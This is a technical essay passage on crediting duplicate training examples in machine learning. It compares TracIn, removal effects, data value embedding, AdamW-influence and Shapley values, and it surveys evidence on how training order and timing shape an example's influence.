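Supporters of equal credit might calculate both values themselves. With one example per step, Nowak and Radzik's value is the average TracInIdeal score over all training orders, and Sánchez and Bergantiños's value is the Shapley value of the order-averaged utility. In the three-step run, each copy received 0.254 under the first and 0.225 under the second.

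In a game of this kind, a symmetry axiom has to compare contributors place by place. Two contributors are interchangeable if, for any ordered group that contains neither of them, adding either one at the same place gives the group the same worth. Identical training examples always meet this condition, because the model sees the same content at every step whichever one is added. Swapping them in a group that contains both also leaves its worth unchanged, so they receive equal credit under both values.

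Nowak and Radzik's value doesn't need symmetry as an assumption. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains that any ordered game is a weighted sum of simple ones, in which a group has worth only if certain contributors have joined in a certain order. In each simple game, only the last of those contributors can add anything by joining at the end, so the null player axiom gives everyone else zero and efficiency gives that contributor all the credit. The weighted sum of these scores is each contributor's score in the original game. So a game can take full account of training order without favouring the early copy. TracIn gives the two copies different credit because it uses only the order that happened.

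### When coming first deserves more credit

Suppose two journalists independently write the same one-line report, and a random shuffle decides which report comes first in training. Neither journalist relied on the other, so the usual reason for crediting an original more than its copy doesn't apply. A rule that follows the order of arrival would still credit one journalist for what both supplied, and treat the other as having merely repeated it.

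TracIn doesn't reliably protect originals either. If a packager copies a whole dataset and shuffles the copies in with the originals, each copy is as likely as its original to come first. On average, the packager gets half of the TracInIdeal credit, the same share as under symmetry. To protect the authors, the rule has to follow the order of creation, which requires a record of who copied whom.

Arriving first can also reduce a supplier's credit. If one supplier provides photographs and another later provides the labels that make them usable, the photographs may add nothing when they arrive, in which case the labels get all the credit. In a later revision of their paper, Zheng and colleagues work out when order helps or hurts for two groups of data: a group earns more by entering first if the two overlap, and by entering second if they complement each other. Zheng and colleagues accept that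 the method cannot by itself stop people from manipulating timestamps or records of origin, and a supplier could profit by making its data appear to have arrived earlier or later than it did.

The revision recommends ordinary Data Shapley when the production process gives no defensible reason to put one contribution before another. A random shuffle gives no such reason, so the two journalists belong in the same class.

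Independent suppliers may still deserve different prices when a buyer acquires data in stages. A firm that has already trained a model on one journalist's report gains little from buying an identical report from another. The score on arrival measures that gain, so the firm can use it to decide what the second copy is worth before paying for it. The firm can't use a score that depends on a later shuffle, because neither it nor the journalists know the shuffled order when they agree on a price.

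## Do early and late scores match the effect of removing the example?

Defenders of unequal credit argue that two copies of an example can affect the final model differently because training used them at different times. We can test whether this argument supports TracIn's scores by leaving out each copy in turn and repeating the rest of the run. If it does, removing the copy with the higher score should do more harm. However, removing either copy does equal harm in the two-step run, and removing the copy with the lower score does almost four times as much harm in the three-step run.

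### The removal effect

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, asked how the parameters would differ if one example had been absent from a particular run. Their altered run uses the same starting parameters, batches and learning rates as the original, but drops the missing example's gradient wherever it would have appeared and leaves the rest of the batch unchanged. If the example was the only one in its batch, the parameters don't change at that step.

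Hara and colleagues dropped the example every time it came up. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang and colleagues drop it at a single step $s$, which makes it possible to compare occurrences. Let $\tilde\theta_T$ be the final parameters of the altered run. The removal effect is

$$R_s(z, z') = \ell(\tilde\theta_T, z') - \ell(\theta_T, z')$$

The effect of removing an occurrence is positive if the final model does worse on the test example without it. Unlike ordinary leave-one-out scores, this definition specifies the order of the training examples in the retrained run.

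| Run | Example | TracInIdeal | Final $w$ without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | A | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| Two-step | B | 0.094 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| Three-step | A | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| Three-step | C | −0.156 | 0.75 | −0.039 |
| Three-step | B | 0.211 | 0.25 | 0.211 |

B's TracInIdeal score matches its removal effect in both runs because B comes last. Leaving out the final update stops the run one step early, so the removal effect is the loss change at that step, which is also the TracInIdeal score. For earlier examples the two measures can differ, because later updates can change the example's effect. C raised the test loss by 0.156 at its own step, but the update on B then removed most of that effect, leaving the final test loss only 0.039 higher than if C had been left out.

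### How later updates change an early contribution

A first-order formula shows what happens to an example's contribution between its own step and the end of training. Instead of deleting $z$ outright at step $s$, give its gradient a weight of $1 - \epsilon$, so that $\epsilon = 0$ is the real run and $\epsilon = 1$ is the run without it. Right after step $s$, the parameters change with $\epsilon$ at the rate

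$$\frac{d\theta_{s+1}}{d\epsilon} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

The next update starts from slightly different parameters, so its gradient is slightly different too. How different depends on the curvature of the training loss. Let $H_t$ now be the Hessian of the training loss on batch $B_t$. Differentiating the SGD update gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\epsilon} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \frac{d\theta_t}{d\epsilon}$$

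where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every later update multiplies the change by another factor of this kind. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the final test loss gives the estimate that Hara and colleagues introduced:

$$R_s(z, z') \approx \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z')^\top \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

with the latest factor on the left.

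If the training loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, each later step multiplies a change in that direction by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, about 37% of the change is left after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. The change lasts where the loss is flat, because the factor is 1, and grows where the loss curves downwards, because the factor is above 1.

TracIn has no such product. It also uses the test gradient at step $s$ rather than at the end of training, so it measures a contribution when it is made and ignores how later updates change it. In the two runs, every example has a curvature of 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later update halves an earlier contribution. In the two-step run, A moved $w$ by 0.5, and B's update reduced that contribution to 0.25. B also moved $w$ by 0.25. The final test gradient is −0.25, so the formula with the product gives each copy 0.0625.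 The true removal effect is 0.094, which differs because the formula ignores the curvature of the test loss. The fast form of HyDRA, which uses the final test gradient but omits the product, gave A 0.125 and B 0.0625. The missing product accounts for all of the remaining gap between the two copies.

In the three-step run, C and B each halve A's contribution, leaving 0.125. B comes last, so its contribution stays at 0.375.

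The formula also explains why influence functions ignore order. Suppose that the parameters, the curvature and the learning rate barely change during training, and that $z$ is equally likely to appear at any of the $T$ steps. Averaging the formula over those positions produces a geometric series:

$$\frac{\eta}{T} \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (I - \eta H)^k \approx \frac{1}{T} H^{-1}$$

With one example per step and a single pass, $T$ equals $n$, and this is the influence function from the first section. Wang and colleagues use this derivation as a criticism, because all three quantities change a lot in real training.

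### Computing the effect for every example at once

Measuring the removal effect directly requires rerunning part of training for each occurrence. Hara and colleagues avoid this by saving the parameters, the batch and the learning rate at every step, then working backwards from the end. They start with the final test gradient and multiply it by $I - \eta_t H_t$ at each step, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the Hessian. When they reach a batch, the dot product of the current vector with each example's gradient gives that example's score. Standard software can multiply a vector by the Hessian without building the matrix, but each new test example requires going back through the saved steps again.

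Wang and colleagues remove that last cost. They separate out the part of the formula that doesn't involve the test example and call it the data value embedding:

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

After storing these vectors, a program can score any test example, even one chosen after training, by taking the dot product of that example's final gradient with each vector.

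To compute the embeddings, Wang and colleagues replace the Hessian of each batch with a sum of matrices, one for each example in the batch. An example whose gradient at that step is $g$ contributes the matrix $g g^\top$. This sum is a common approximation to the Hessian for the loss used in language models. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. During training, save the gradient of every example in every batch, in compressed form if the model is large.
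2. Start at the last update with a matrix $M$ of zeros.
3. For each example in the current batch, compute $e_t(z) = \eta_t (I - M) \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$.
4. Add $e_t(z) \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top$ to $M$ for each of these examples, and move back one step.

At any point in this process, $M$ summarises how the later updates would alter a change made now. Written out in full, the embedding is

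$$e_s(z) = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{y \in B_t} \big( \nabla \ell(\theta_t, y) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z) \big)\, e_t(y)$$

The first term is the example's own effect on the parameters. The second subtracts something for every later example $y$ whose gradient points in a similar direction. Wang and colleagues describe an early document about quantum computing. If many similar documents follow it, the early one matters less, because the model would have learned much the same thing from them. The early document keeps its influence if it remains one of only a few.

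The method takes fairly little compute after training. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, it processed 668 training examples per second, compared with 42 for an efficient implementation of influence functions. However, it needs the compressed gradients from the original run, which took up about 170 gigabytes for a model trained on 1% of the Pile.

The Hessian approximation can give two copies different scores even when removing either one would have the same effect. In the two-step run, it would replace the true curvature of 1 at B's step with B's squared gradient, 0.25. A would then score 0.109 and B 0.0625, although their removal effects are equal. This is a harsh test because the approximation isn't meant for squared error, but it shows that unequal scores from data value embedding don't prove unequal effects.

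### When two copies have exactly the same effect

The equal removal effects in the two-step run don't depend on its simple loss function. Suppose training uses plain SGD with one example per batch, and two copies of an example appear consecutively with the same learning rate. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters just before the first copy. If either copy is removed, the remaining one makes the same update from $\theta_s$. The rest of the run then proceeds identically, so both altered runs produce the same final model. The removal effects are therefore equal for any loss, convex or not, and for every test example.

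The gap between A's and B's TracInIdeal scores therefore has no counterpart in what each copy did for the final model.

The removal effects can differ if the learning rate changes between steps or the optimizer uses momentum. With a learning rate of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the removal effects are 0.211 and 0.055, so A matters more. TracInIdeal gives 0.375 and 0.055, which is the right order but too wide a gap. Momentum can also break the tie. If each update uses the current gradient plus half of the previous update's direction, the full two-step run ends at $w = 1$, with no test loss. Without A it ends at 0.5, and without B it ends at 0.75, because A's gradient contributes again at the second step. The removal effects are then 0.125 for A and 0.031 for B.

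*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) points out that the usual analysis of training order covers only updates without memory. An optimiser that keeps running averages can add an order effect proportional to the learning rate, which is larger than plain SGD's effect, proportional to the square of the learning rate. Most large models train with such an optimiser, so exact ties between neighbouring copies are probably rare. The remaining question is whether the scores reflect the real differences between copies.

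### Why separated copies differ

When another example comes between the copies, the training order depends on which copy is removed. In the three-step run, removing A leaves C and then B, and removing B leaves A and then C. Since A and B have the same content, the two runs differ only in whether that content comes before or after C.

Start from parameters $\theta$ and write $g_A$, $g_C$, $H_A$ and $H_C$ for the gradients and Hessians of the two examples there. After an update on A, the gradient of C is no longer $g_C$ but approximately

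$$g_C - \eta H_C\, g_A$$

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, calls the correction an entanglement term, since it belongs to neither example alone. Its size depends on how far A moved the parameters and how sharply C's loss curves in that direction. The two orders therefore end at

$$\theta_{AC} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_C + \eta^2 H_C\, g_A$$

$$\theta_{CA} \approx \theta - \eta g_C - \eta g_A + \eta^2 H_A\, g_C$$

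The first-order terms are the same in both and cancel when we subtract:

$$\theta_{AC} - \theta_{CA} = \eta^2 (H_C\, g_A - H_A\, g_C) + O(\eta^3)$$

If this difference is zero, the updates commute to second order, and it hardly matters which comes first. Identical examples commute exactly, which also explains why neighbouring copies tie. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves the formula for losses that are smooth enough, and identifies the bracketed expression as a Lie bracket, the standard measure of how far two flows fail to commute. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) checked the formula numerically and found that, for learning rates up to 0.01, the measured gap between the two orders was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted gap. That check covers one small step on each task, and the formula is much less reliable over hundreds of steps.

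In the three-step run, $g_A$ is −1 and $g_C$ is 0 at the start, and both Hessians are 1. The formula gives a difference of $0.25 \times (-1)$, or −0.25. This matches the actual results, since training on A and then C ends at 0.25, and training on C and then A ends at 0.5. The test losses are 0.281 and 0.125, so removing B leaves the loss 0.156 higher than removing A does. This equals the difference between their removal effects, which are 0.211 for B and 0.055 for A.

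TracInIdeal ranks the copies the wrong way round because A's score takes no account of C's update, which undid half of A's work.

To second order, the differences add up when several updates separate the copies. With $k$ examples $C_1, \dots, C_k$ in between, the total is

$$\eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{k} (H_{C_j}\, g_A - H_A\, g_{C_j})$$

Late in training, the gradients of the other examples often roughly cancel, so the second part of the sum is small. The curvature usually doesn't cancel, so the first part keeps growing with $k$. For a helpful example in a region where the loss curves upwards, removing the late copy therefore tends to have the larger effect, although a falling learning rate increases the early copy's effect relative to the late copy's. TracIn tends to give more credit to whichever copy was seen when the test loss was higher, so its scores can easily disagree with the removal effects.

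### Whether TracIn should have to predict removals

TracIn's defenders can reply that the effect of removing an example is the wrong test of its scores. Garima and colleagues present the method as a way to explain how test loss changed between the start and end of training, and dividing that change among the training examples doesn't predict what would happen in any other run. They also object that removal hides an example's importance when the training set contains copies of it.

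The objection to removal is serious. In a run of ten identical copies with the usual learning rate of 0.5, the copies together would remove almost all of the test loss of 0.5, but leaving out any one of them would raise the final loss by only 0.0000014. The ten removal effects would therefore add up to almost zero. In the two-step run, the removal effects add up to 0.188, although the loss fell by 0.469. TracInIdeal's scores add up to the full drop in loss in both cases.

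But TracInIdeal achieves this for the ten copies by giving the first 0.375 and the last 0.0000014, a ratio of 262,144 to one, even though leaving out either has the same effect. Removing copies one at a time hides their importance, which is a reason to remove them as a group but not to divide their total effect unequally. Removing both copies from the two-step run raises the test loss by 0.469, the full amount by which training lowered it. The Shapley value under retraining in the same order divides this total equally, giving each copy 0.234.

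I think the defence works for TracIn as a record of when the test loss fell. It fails for the stronger claim that the early copy's higher score reflects a larger effect on the finished model. Saying that A deserves more credit because the order of training shaped the model is a claim about how the model would otherwise have turned out, and the removal effect is the natural way to check it.

*MathaMAGICal* compared two methods of predicting the results of retraining real networks without certain groups of examples. One was the exact derivative of the final loss through 100-step stretches of training. The other was a dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, which is close to the form of TracInCP that needs the least compute. The derivative had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.99 with the retraining results, while the dot product's was near zero. TracIn computed at every step might do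 better than one checkpoint, but the comparison suggests that the later updates contain much of the information needed to predict the effect of removing examples.

### How well the estimates match retraining

A method that includes the later updates should in principle give examples unequal scores only when removing them has unequal effects. Researchers have tested this by retraining without particular examples and comparing the results with the scores.

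Hara and colleagues used small datasets so that they could remove every example in turn. Each dataset had 200 training examples, drawn from census records, newsgroup posts or handwritten digits, and they repeated the experiment with 100 different samples. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.93 and 0.95 for logistic regression. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on the census records and 0.45 on the other two datasets. Influence functions had lower values in all six comparisons, between 0.27 and 0.54 for the network.

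Wang and colleagues tested data value embedding on a tenth of the MNIST digits. They trained small networks with plain SGD for up to ten epochs, chose 100 training images at random and retrained without each one. One test left the image out of the last epoch only, and the other left it out of every epoch and added up its scores. For a network with two convolutional layers, the rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.818 in the last-epoch test and 0.682 in the all-epoch test. For a network without convolutional layers, influence function scores had almost no correlation with the retraining results. These scores were also the same in both tests, because influence functions can't represent the removal of a single use of an image.

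These good results don't settle whether the scores of early and late copies are comparable. The only test of single occurrences used the final epoch, when few later updates remained to complicate the estimate. The all-epoch test includes early uses, but only adds their scores to those of later uses.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, while the embedding formula assumes plain SGD. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to decide how far to move each parameter. Leaving out an example changes both averages, which then alter later updates even where the loss has no curvature. Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence, a version of the estimate for this optimiser. It removes a fraction of the example's gradient before the optimiser processes it,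 then tracks the resulting change through the parameters and both averages. It needs about three times as much memory and computing as the SGD version, which they call SGD-influence.

They compared the two methods' scores with the true effect of removing an example in four settings. They retrained each small image network without each of 200 examples, one at a time, and did the same for each language model with 50 examples. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison, all for models trained with AdamW.

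| Model and training data | Updates | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 78 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 78 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 48 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
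| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 64 | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence was better every time. When Deng and colleagues trained the image networks with SGD instead, the ranking reversed. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence reached 0.707 on the fully connected network and AdamW-influence only 0.047. So the improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimiser that trained the model.

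The highest correlations come from runs in which the models could hardly have changed. AdamW moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so 78 updates at $10^{-5}$ can move a parameter by at most about 0.0008. At $10^{-3}$, a common setting for small networks, even the corrected method's scores were only weakly related to the actual effect of removing an example. Every run in the table had fewer than 100 updates.

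### Why early scores are the least reliable

Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. The formula treats each later update as responding in proportion to the missing example. The real response is more complicated, so each update adds a small error, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run. More error can build up for an early occurrence than for a late one because more updates follow it.

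Their measurements on the two image networks follow this pattern. At all three learning rates they examined, as the occurrence moved closer to the end of training, the error in the estimated parameter change fell and the ranking of examples within a batch improved. For the last few steps the rankings were almost perfect, even at a learning rate that gave poor scores over the whole run.

Longer runs also made the approximation less accurate, especially at the higher learning rate. Doubling the number of GPT-2's training examples, which doubled the updates from 48 to 96, lowered the rank correlation of AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$.

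The theory is less clear about very long runs. Hara and colleagues' bound on the error for non-convex losses grows rapidly with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't grow, but they assumed that the curvature falls during training and that longer runs use smaller learning rates, so that the rates add up to no more than a fixed total however many steps there are. A longer run therefore takes more steps without moving the model's parameters further, which is not how developers usually lengthen training.

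In *MathaMAGICal*, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it was calculated backwards through 30,518 updates, until 44.7% of the scores overflowed, meaning they were too large for the computer to represent. These were presumably the scores of the earlier examples, since the growth builds up from the end of training. Scores can also fail over shorter stretches, as in a window of 400 steps where their correlation with retraining was −0.08, although the batches in that window were also smaller, which may account for part of the drop.

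If one copy of an example appears at step 100 of a long training run and another appears near the end, the late copy's score may be nearly exact while the early copy's is close to meaningless. The difference between the scores then combines a real effect of timing with an error that is almost entirely in the early score, so a large difference is not evidence that the real effect is large.

Deng and colleagues derived a formula that estimates each score's error from the original run, without retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the two image networks, so it could at least help identify which scores to distrust. For a dispute about one pair of copies, measuring the two removal effects directly is simpler. With a full record of the run, this takes one rerun from just before each copy, which means repeating almost all of the training for the early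 copy and very little for the late one.

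## How much timing changes what an example does

Retraining without each copy of an example in turn can show which copy mattered more in one run, but not whether the same copy would matter more in another. If early and late copies differ in the same way across runs, equal credit hides a real difference. Supporters of equal credit can fairly attribute the difference to luck if which copy matters more depends on the random seed. Researchers have found large timing effects for kinds of text and for large blocks of repeated text, but there is much less evidence for single examples.

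### Three phases of influence in pretraining

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and scored every training batch with data value embedding, their estimate of the removal effect. The average score was very high for roughly the first 2,000 steps, while the loss was falling fast. It then dropped and stayed low through the early and middle part of training. After that, later batches scored steadily higher.

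Their explanation is that later updates gradually reduce an example's effect. Gradients in the first phase are so large, and shrink so quickly afterwards, that much of the effect remains. After that phase, gradients are all of similar size, so two examples differ mainly in how many updates follow them, and the later one keeps more of its effect.

To compare batches fairly, Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate at that step, so the three phases show how much a step of fixed size would matter at each point in training. The effects of the actual steps may follow a different pattern, because the learning rate was low near both ends of training, where the adjusted scores are highest. It rose during the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If a cosine schedule falls to zero, the rate nine tenths of the way through is about 2.4% of its peak, so an adjusted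 score there would have to be about forty times as high as one at the peak to represent the same actual effect.

A separate test suggests that the first phase matters in practice too. For each batch, the researchers drew twice as many candidate examples as they needed and kept those whose gradients best matched the gradient on held-out text. Selecting examples this way only in the first phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting them throughout. Selecting them in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement.

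The same three phases appeared in GPT-2 trained from scratch, whether on the Pile or on Wikipedia text. The late rise disappeared when a pretrained GPT-2 was trained further on the Pile. Each curve averages over different batches, and the paper reports no repeat of a run with the data in another order. Because shuffling assigns text to batches at random, the averages are still a fair comparison of early and late positions for a typical example, but they can't show how much any particular example gains or loses from its position.

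### A copy followed by its twin

As the quantum computing example showed, an early example's influence fades most when similar data follow it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting, because the model still knows the material but could have learned it from the later examples. They note that the early example matters less if the later ones are identical to it.

Fading by itself favours neither copy, because both lose influence. The late copy's update reduces the early copy's effect, but that update is itself smaller because the model has already learned from the early copy. For neighbouring copies with the same learning rate, the two reductions are equal, so removing either copy has the same effect in the two-step run.

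Wang and colleagues also followed one text through three epochs of GPT-2 training on Wikipedia. They used a training passage about a military video game as the test example, so the most influential training text should have been that same passage. A different passage, about war history, ranked highest after the first epoch, but the video game passage ranked highest after the second and third. They attribute the early result to the video game passage's place in the phase of low influence. This compares identical text at different times, but it is one passage in one run, and the model had also seen it more often by the later checkpoints.

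### When an example helps early and harms later

Timing can also change whether an example helps or hurts. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it with the sparrow, since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made it worse at the sparrow.

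They measured this with a Bayesian influence function, which works at any checkpoint and avoids the inverse Hessian. The method samples many parameter settings near the checkpoint, favouring those with low training loss, and records the loss on both examples at each setting. The score is

$$\text{BIF}(z, z') = -\text{Cov}\big(\ell(\theta, z),\, \ell(\theta, z')\big)$$

If the two losses tend to fall together, the score is negative, and giving $z$ more weight should lower the loss on $z'$. Retraining the network without the dog gave similar curves.

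To test timing directly, they left the dog out for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training. With the cat as the test example, leaving the dog out did the most harm around epoch 3,000 and helped the most around epoch 6,000. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

Unlike the study of phases, this experiment removes the same example at different times. But Lee and colleagues added up the change in loss during each 100-epoch window rather than measuring it at the end of training. A gap at epoch 3,000 may well have closed by the end of the run at epoch 10,000, because such a network can eventually fit all eight examples. And every update used the full dataset, so there was no data order to vary.

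If the same reversal happened in ordinary training, two copies of the dog could get TracIn scores with opposite signs, and giving them equal credit would hide the difference. Lee and colleagues point out a similar drawback of adding up an example's scores over a run. An example that helped a lot early and did as much harm later could have a total near zero.

They also found reversals in language models. In a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters, training on opening brackets at first helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. They also studied induction, in which a model predicts that a word will be followed by the same word that followed it earlier in the text. Influence among the words in such patterns began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. These results are averages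 over many different words, measured at checkpoints of a single run.

In a further experiment, they trained a 3-million-parameter model several times with the same starting parameters and data order. In each run they quadrupled the weight of induction patterns for 500 steps, beginning at a different point. The extra weight delayed induction or prevented the model from learning it properly when applied near the start, made little difference from step 2,000, and sped learning up from step 4,000 or 5,000. Timing must have caused these differences, since the runs were otherwise the same. However, each window contained different text, they used only one seed, and their main measure was how strongly parts of the network performed induction, which does not necessarily track the final loss.

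### Which kinds of text matter when

Whole categories of text show timing effects too. With mathematical text as the test data, In-Run Data Shapley gave general web pages positive scores for the first few steps of GPT-2's training. Their scores soon turned negative and then settled near zero, while scientific papers received a share of the credit far larger than their share of the data. This is probably because the model can learn grammar and common knowledge from almost any text at first, but later needs more specialised material. The result comes from one run, and the pages were different at each step.

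*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* avoids choosing a test set. It scores each update by how much closer it brings the parameters to those of the finished model:

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta_T - \theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

and then divides the score among the examples in the batch. Literature scored relatively well early in training, and science and computing did better later. In models with 160 million parameters, this shift looked almost the same when only the starting parameters changed and varied somewhat more when only the data order changed. So at least one timing effect recurs across runs.

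It is less clear what this shift implies about credit. It did not consistently appear when the researchers switched to TracIn-style scores for the loss on particular subjects. Their measure also puts the largest contributions in the middle of training, around step 40,000 of 143,000, where Wang and colleagues' adjusted scores are low. The two results don't contradict each other, because one measures movement towards the final parameters and the other measures reduction in the final test loss, and only Wang and colleagues divided by the learning rate. But whether early examples matter more can depend on the measure. The researchers also sampled different texts in each part of training, so their results can't show how a text's contribution would change if it were moved.

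### Moving the same text to another part of training

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing identical examples. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of six language models, each with a billion parameters. Some texts appeared once and others up to 256 times. Two models each saw the texts in only one half of training, and the other four each saw them in only one quarter.

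The model that saw the texts in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while the model that saw them in the last quarter had memorised more than a comparison model that saw them throughout. Saved checkpoints showed that models could learn the texts and then forget them once copies stopped appearing.

This timing effect is large, and it runs opposite to TracIn, which usually gives early copies more credit. If one of the inserted texts is also the test example, TracInIdeal would credit the copies in the first quarter with the loss they removed at the time, and would give negative scores to any later text that made the model forget them. The early copies could therefore score high even though the finished model had forgotten them.

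Wei and colleagues moved all the copies of a text together and trained one model for each period, so they couldn't compare periods across several data orders. They also tested how well models remembered the inserted texts, but a text's effect on other test examples may depend on timing differently.

Models seem to learn text best at one stage of training but retain it best if they see it at another. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, describes evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training but progressively forget earlier data unless they see it again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that models were more likely to memorise email addresses immediately if they saw them near the beginning of training. They often forgot the addresses later, and some became extractable again at later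 checkpoints. The paper suggests that chance may play a larger part than researchers had thought in determining which examples a model memorises.

For individual texts, the lasting effects of timing look real but small. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether the probabilities a Pythia model assigns to its training texts reflect the order in which it was trained on them. The order was still detectable after 70,000 further steps, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$. The test pooled 40,000 short pieces of text, so even a weak correlation could produce a p-value that small. If the p-value came from an ordinary rank correlation, the correlation was only about 0.09.

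*Fresh in memory* (2025) trained models in two stages and tried to tell from their internal activity which stage had contained a given question. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The signal vanished after further training on a mixture of data from both stages.

Moving a whole dataset can have more obvious effects. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data improved later question answering most when it came before any training on ordinary language. Adding three more phases of the same data had mixed effects. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) divided a fixed amount of specialised data between pretraining and a later stage. Putting more of it in the later stage gave a better fit at first, but putting some in pretraining helped the model keep the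 skill through further training.

The effect of timing can also depend on the amount of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that a high proportion of code helped models if it began early but harmed them if it began late. The best position for a dataset is therefore weak evidence of the best position for one of its examples, since moving a single example barely changes the mixture.

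### The same examples in four orders

LeDoux reports the largest effect of order. LeDoux trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The four training runs started from the same parameters and used the same 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, but each run used a different order.

| Order of the examples | Test accuracy in the main run | Other seeds |
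|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after dividing by 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 | Five of six seeds succeeded within 700 epochs |
| One random order, the same in every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 | All six seeds succeeded within 700 epochs |
| A new random order in every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | Not tested |
| Sorted by the correct answer | About 0.01%, the level of chance, after 5,000 epochs | Not tested |

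The order of the examples decided whether this model learned the rule, but whether a particular example came early or late did not matter. A fixed random order worked with all six seeds, whichever examples came first. LeDoux attributes the effect of order to the entanglement terms, the changes that each update makes to the next gradient, which can build up in one direction when the same sequence repeats for hundreds of epochs but mostly cancel out when the examples are reshuffled. The sorted order also affected the solution, in which the network represented numbers with waves whose basic frequency was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to a whole number.

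LeDoux also estimated that order accounts for about 85% of the size of each epoch's total gradient. The share was 87% with fresh shuffling, when the model memorised its training examples and learned almost nothing general. A large share of the gradient can therefore depend on order without much lasting effect on what the model learns.

The effect was also modest when data were plentiful. With 97 in place of 9,973 and a training set containing about a quarter of all pairs, the model learned the rule under both fixed orders and fresh shuffling. It learned about 20% faster under the fixed orders, in a test with one seed. A language model that makes a single pass through its data never repeats an order, so such effects cannot build up across epochs.

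### Separating the place from the seed

None of these studies tries one example at many positions in training, over many seeds, and measures the finished model each time. Research on whole runs suggests that the seeds would matter a great deal. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined ten sets of starting parameters with ten data orders and measured how well the models generalised after fine-tuning. The best of the ten original pairings scored 0.41, but its starting parameters averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged only 0.18 with other starting parameters. Across all ten, a pairing's score was almost no use for predicting how its starting parameters or its data order would do in other combinations. Each combination was a single run, so some of this may be noise.

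The results of *Pre-training under infinite compute* also support this. Changing the data order and the starting parameters together gave the final loss a standard deviation of 0.0082, only slightly more than changing either one alone. If the two had acted independently, the standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. These figures imply that about 63% of the variance came from particular combinations of order and starting parameters, but the estimate is rough because each figure comes from only five runs.

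The missing experiment would apply the same analysis to one example. Choose a seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of all the other data, and train without the example. Then repeat the run with the example added to one batch, and record how much lower the final test loss is. Let $E_{sr}$ be that improvement when the example is in place $s$ and the seed is $r$. It splits into four parts:

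$$E_{sr} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_r + \gamma_{sr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the example's average effect, $\alpha_s$ is the advantage of place $s$ across all seeds, $\beta_r$ is how much more the example matters in run $r$ wherever it is placed, and $\gamma_{sr}$ is the advantage specific to place $s$ in run $r$.

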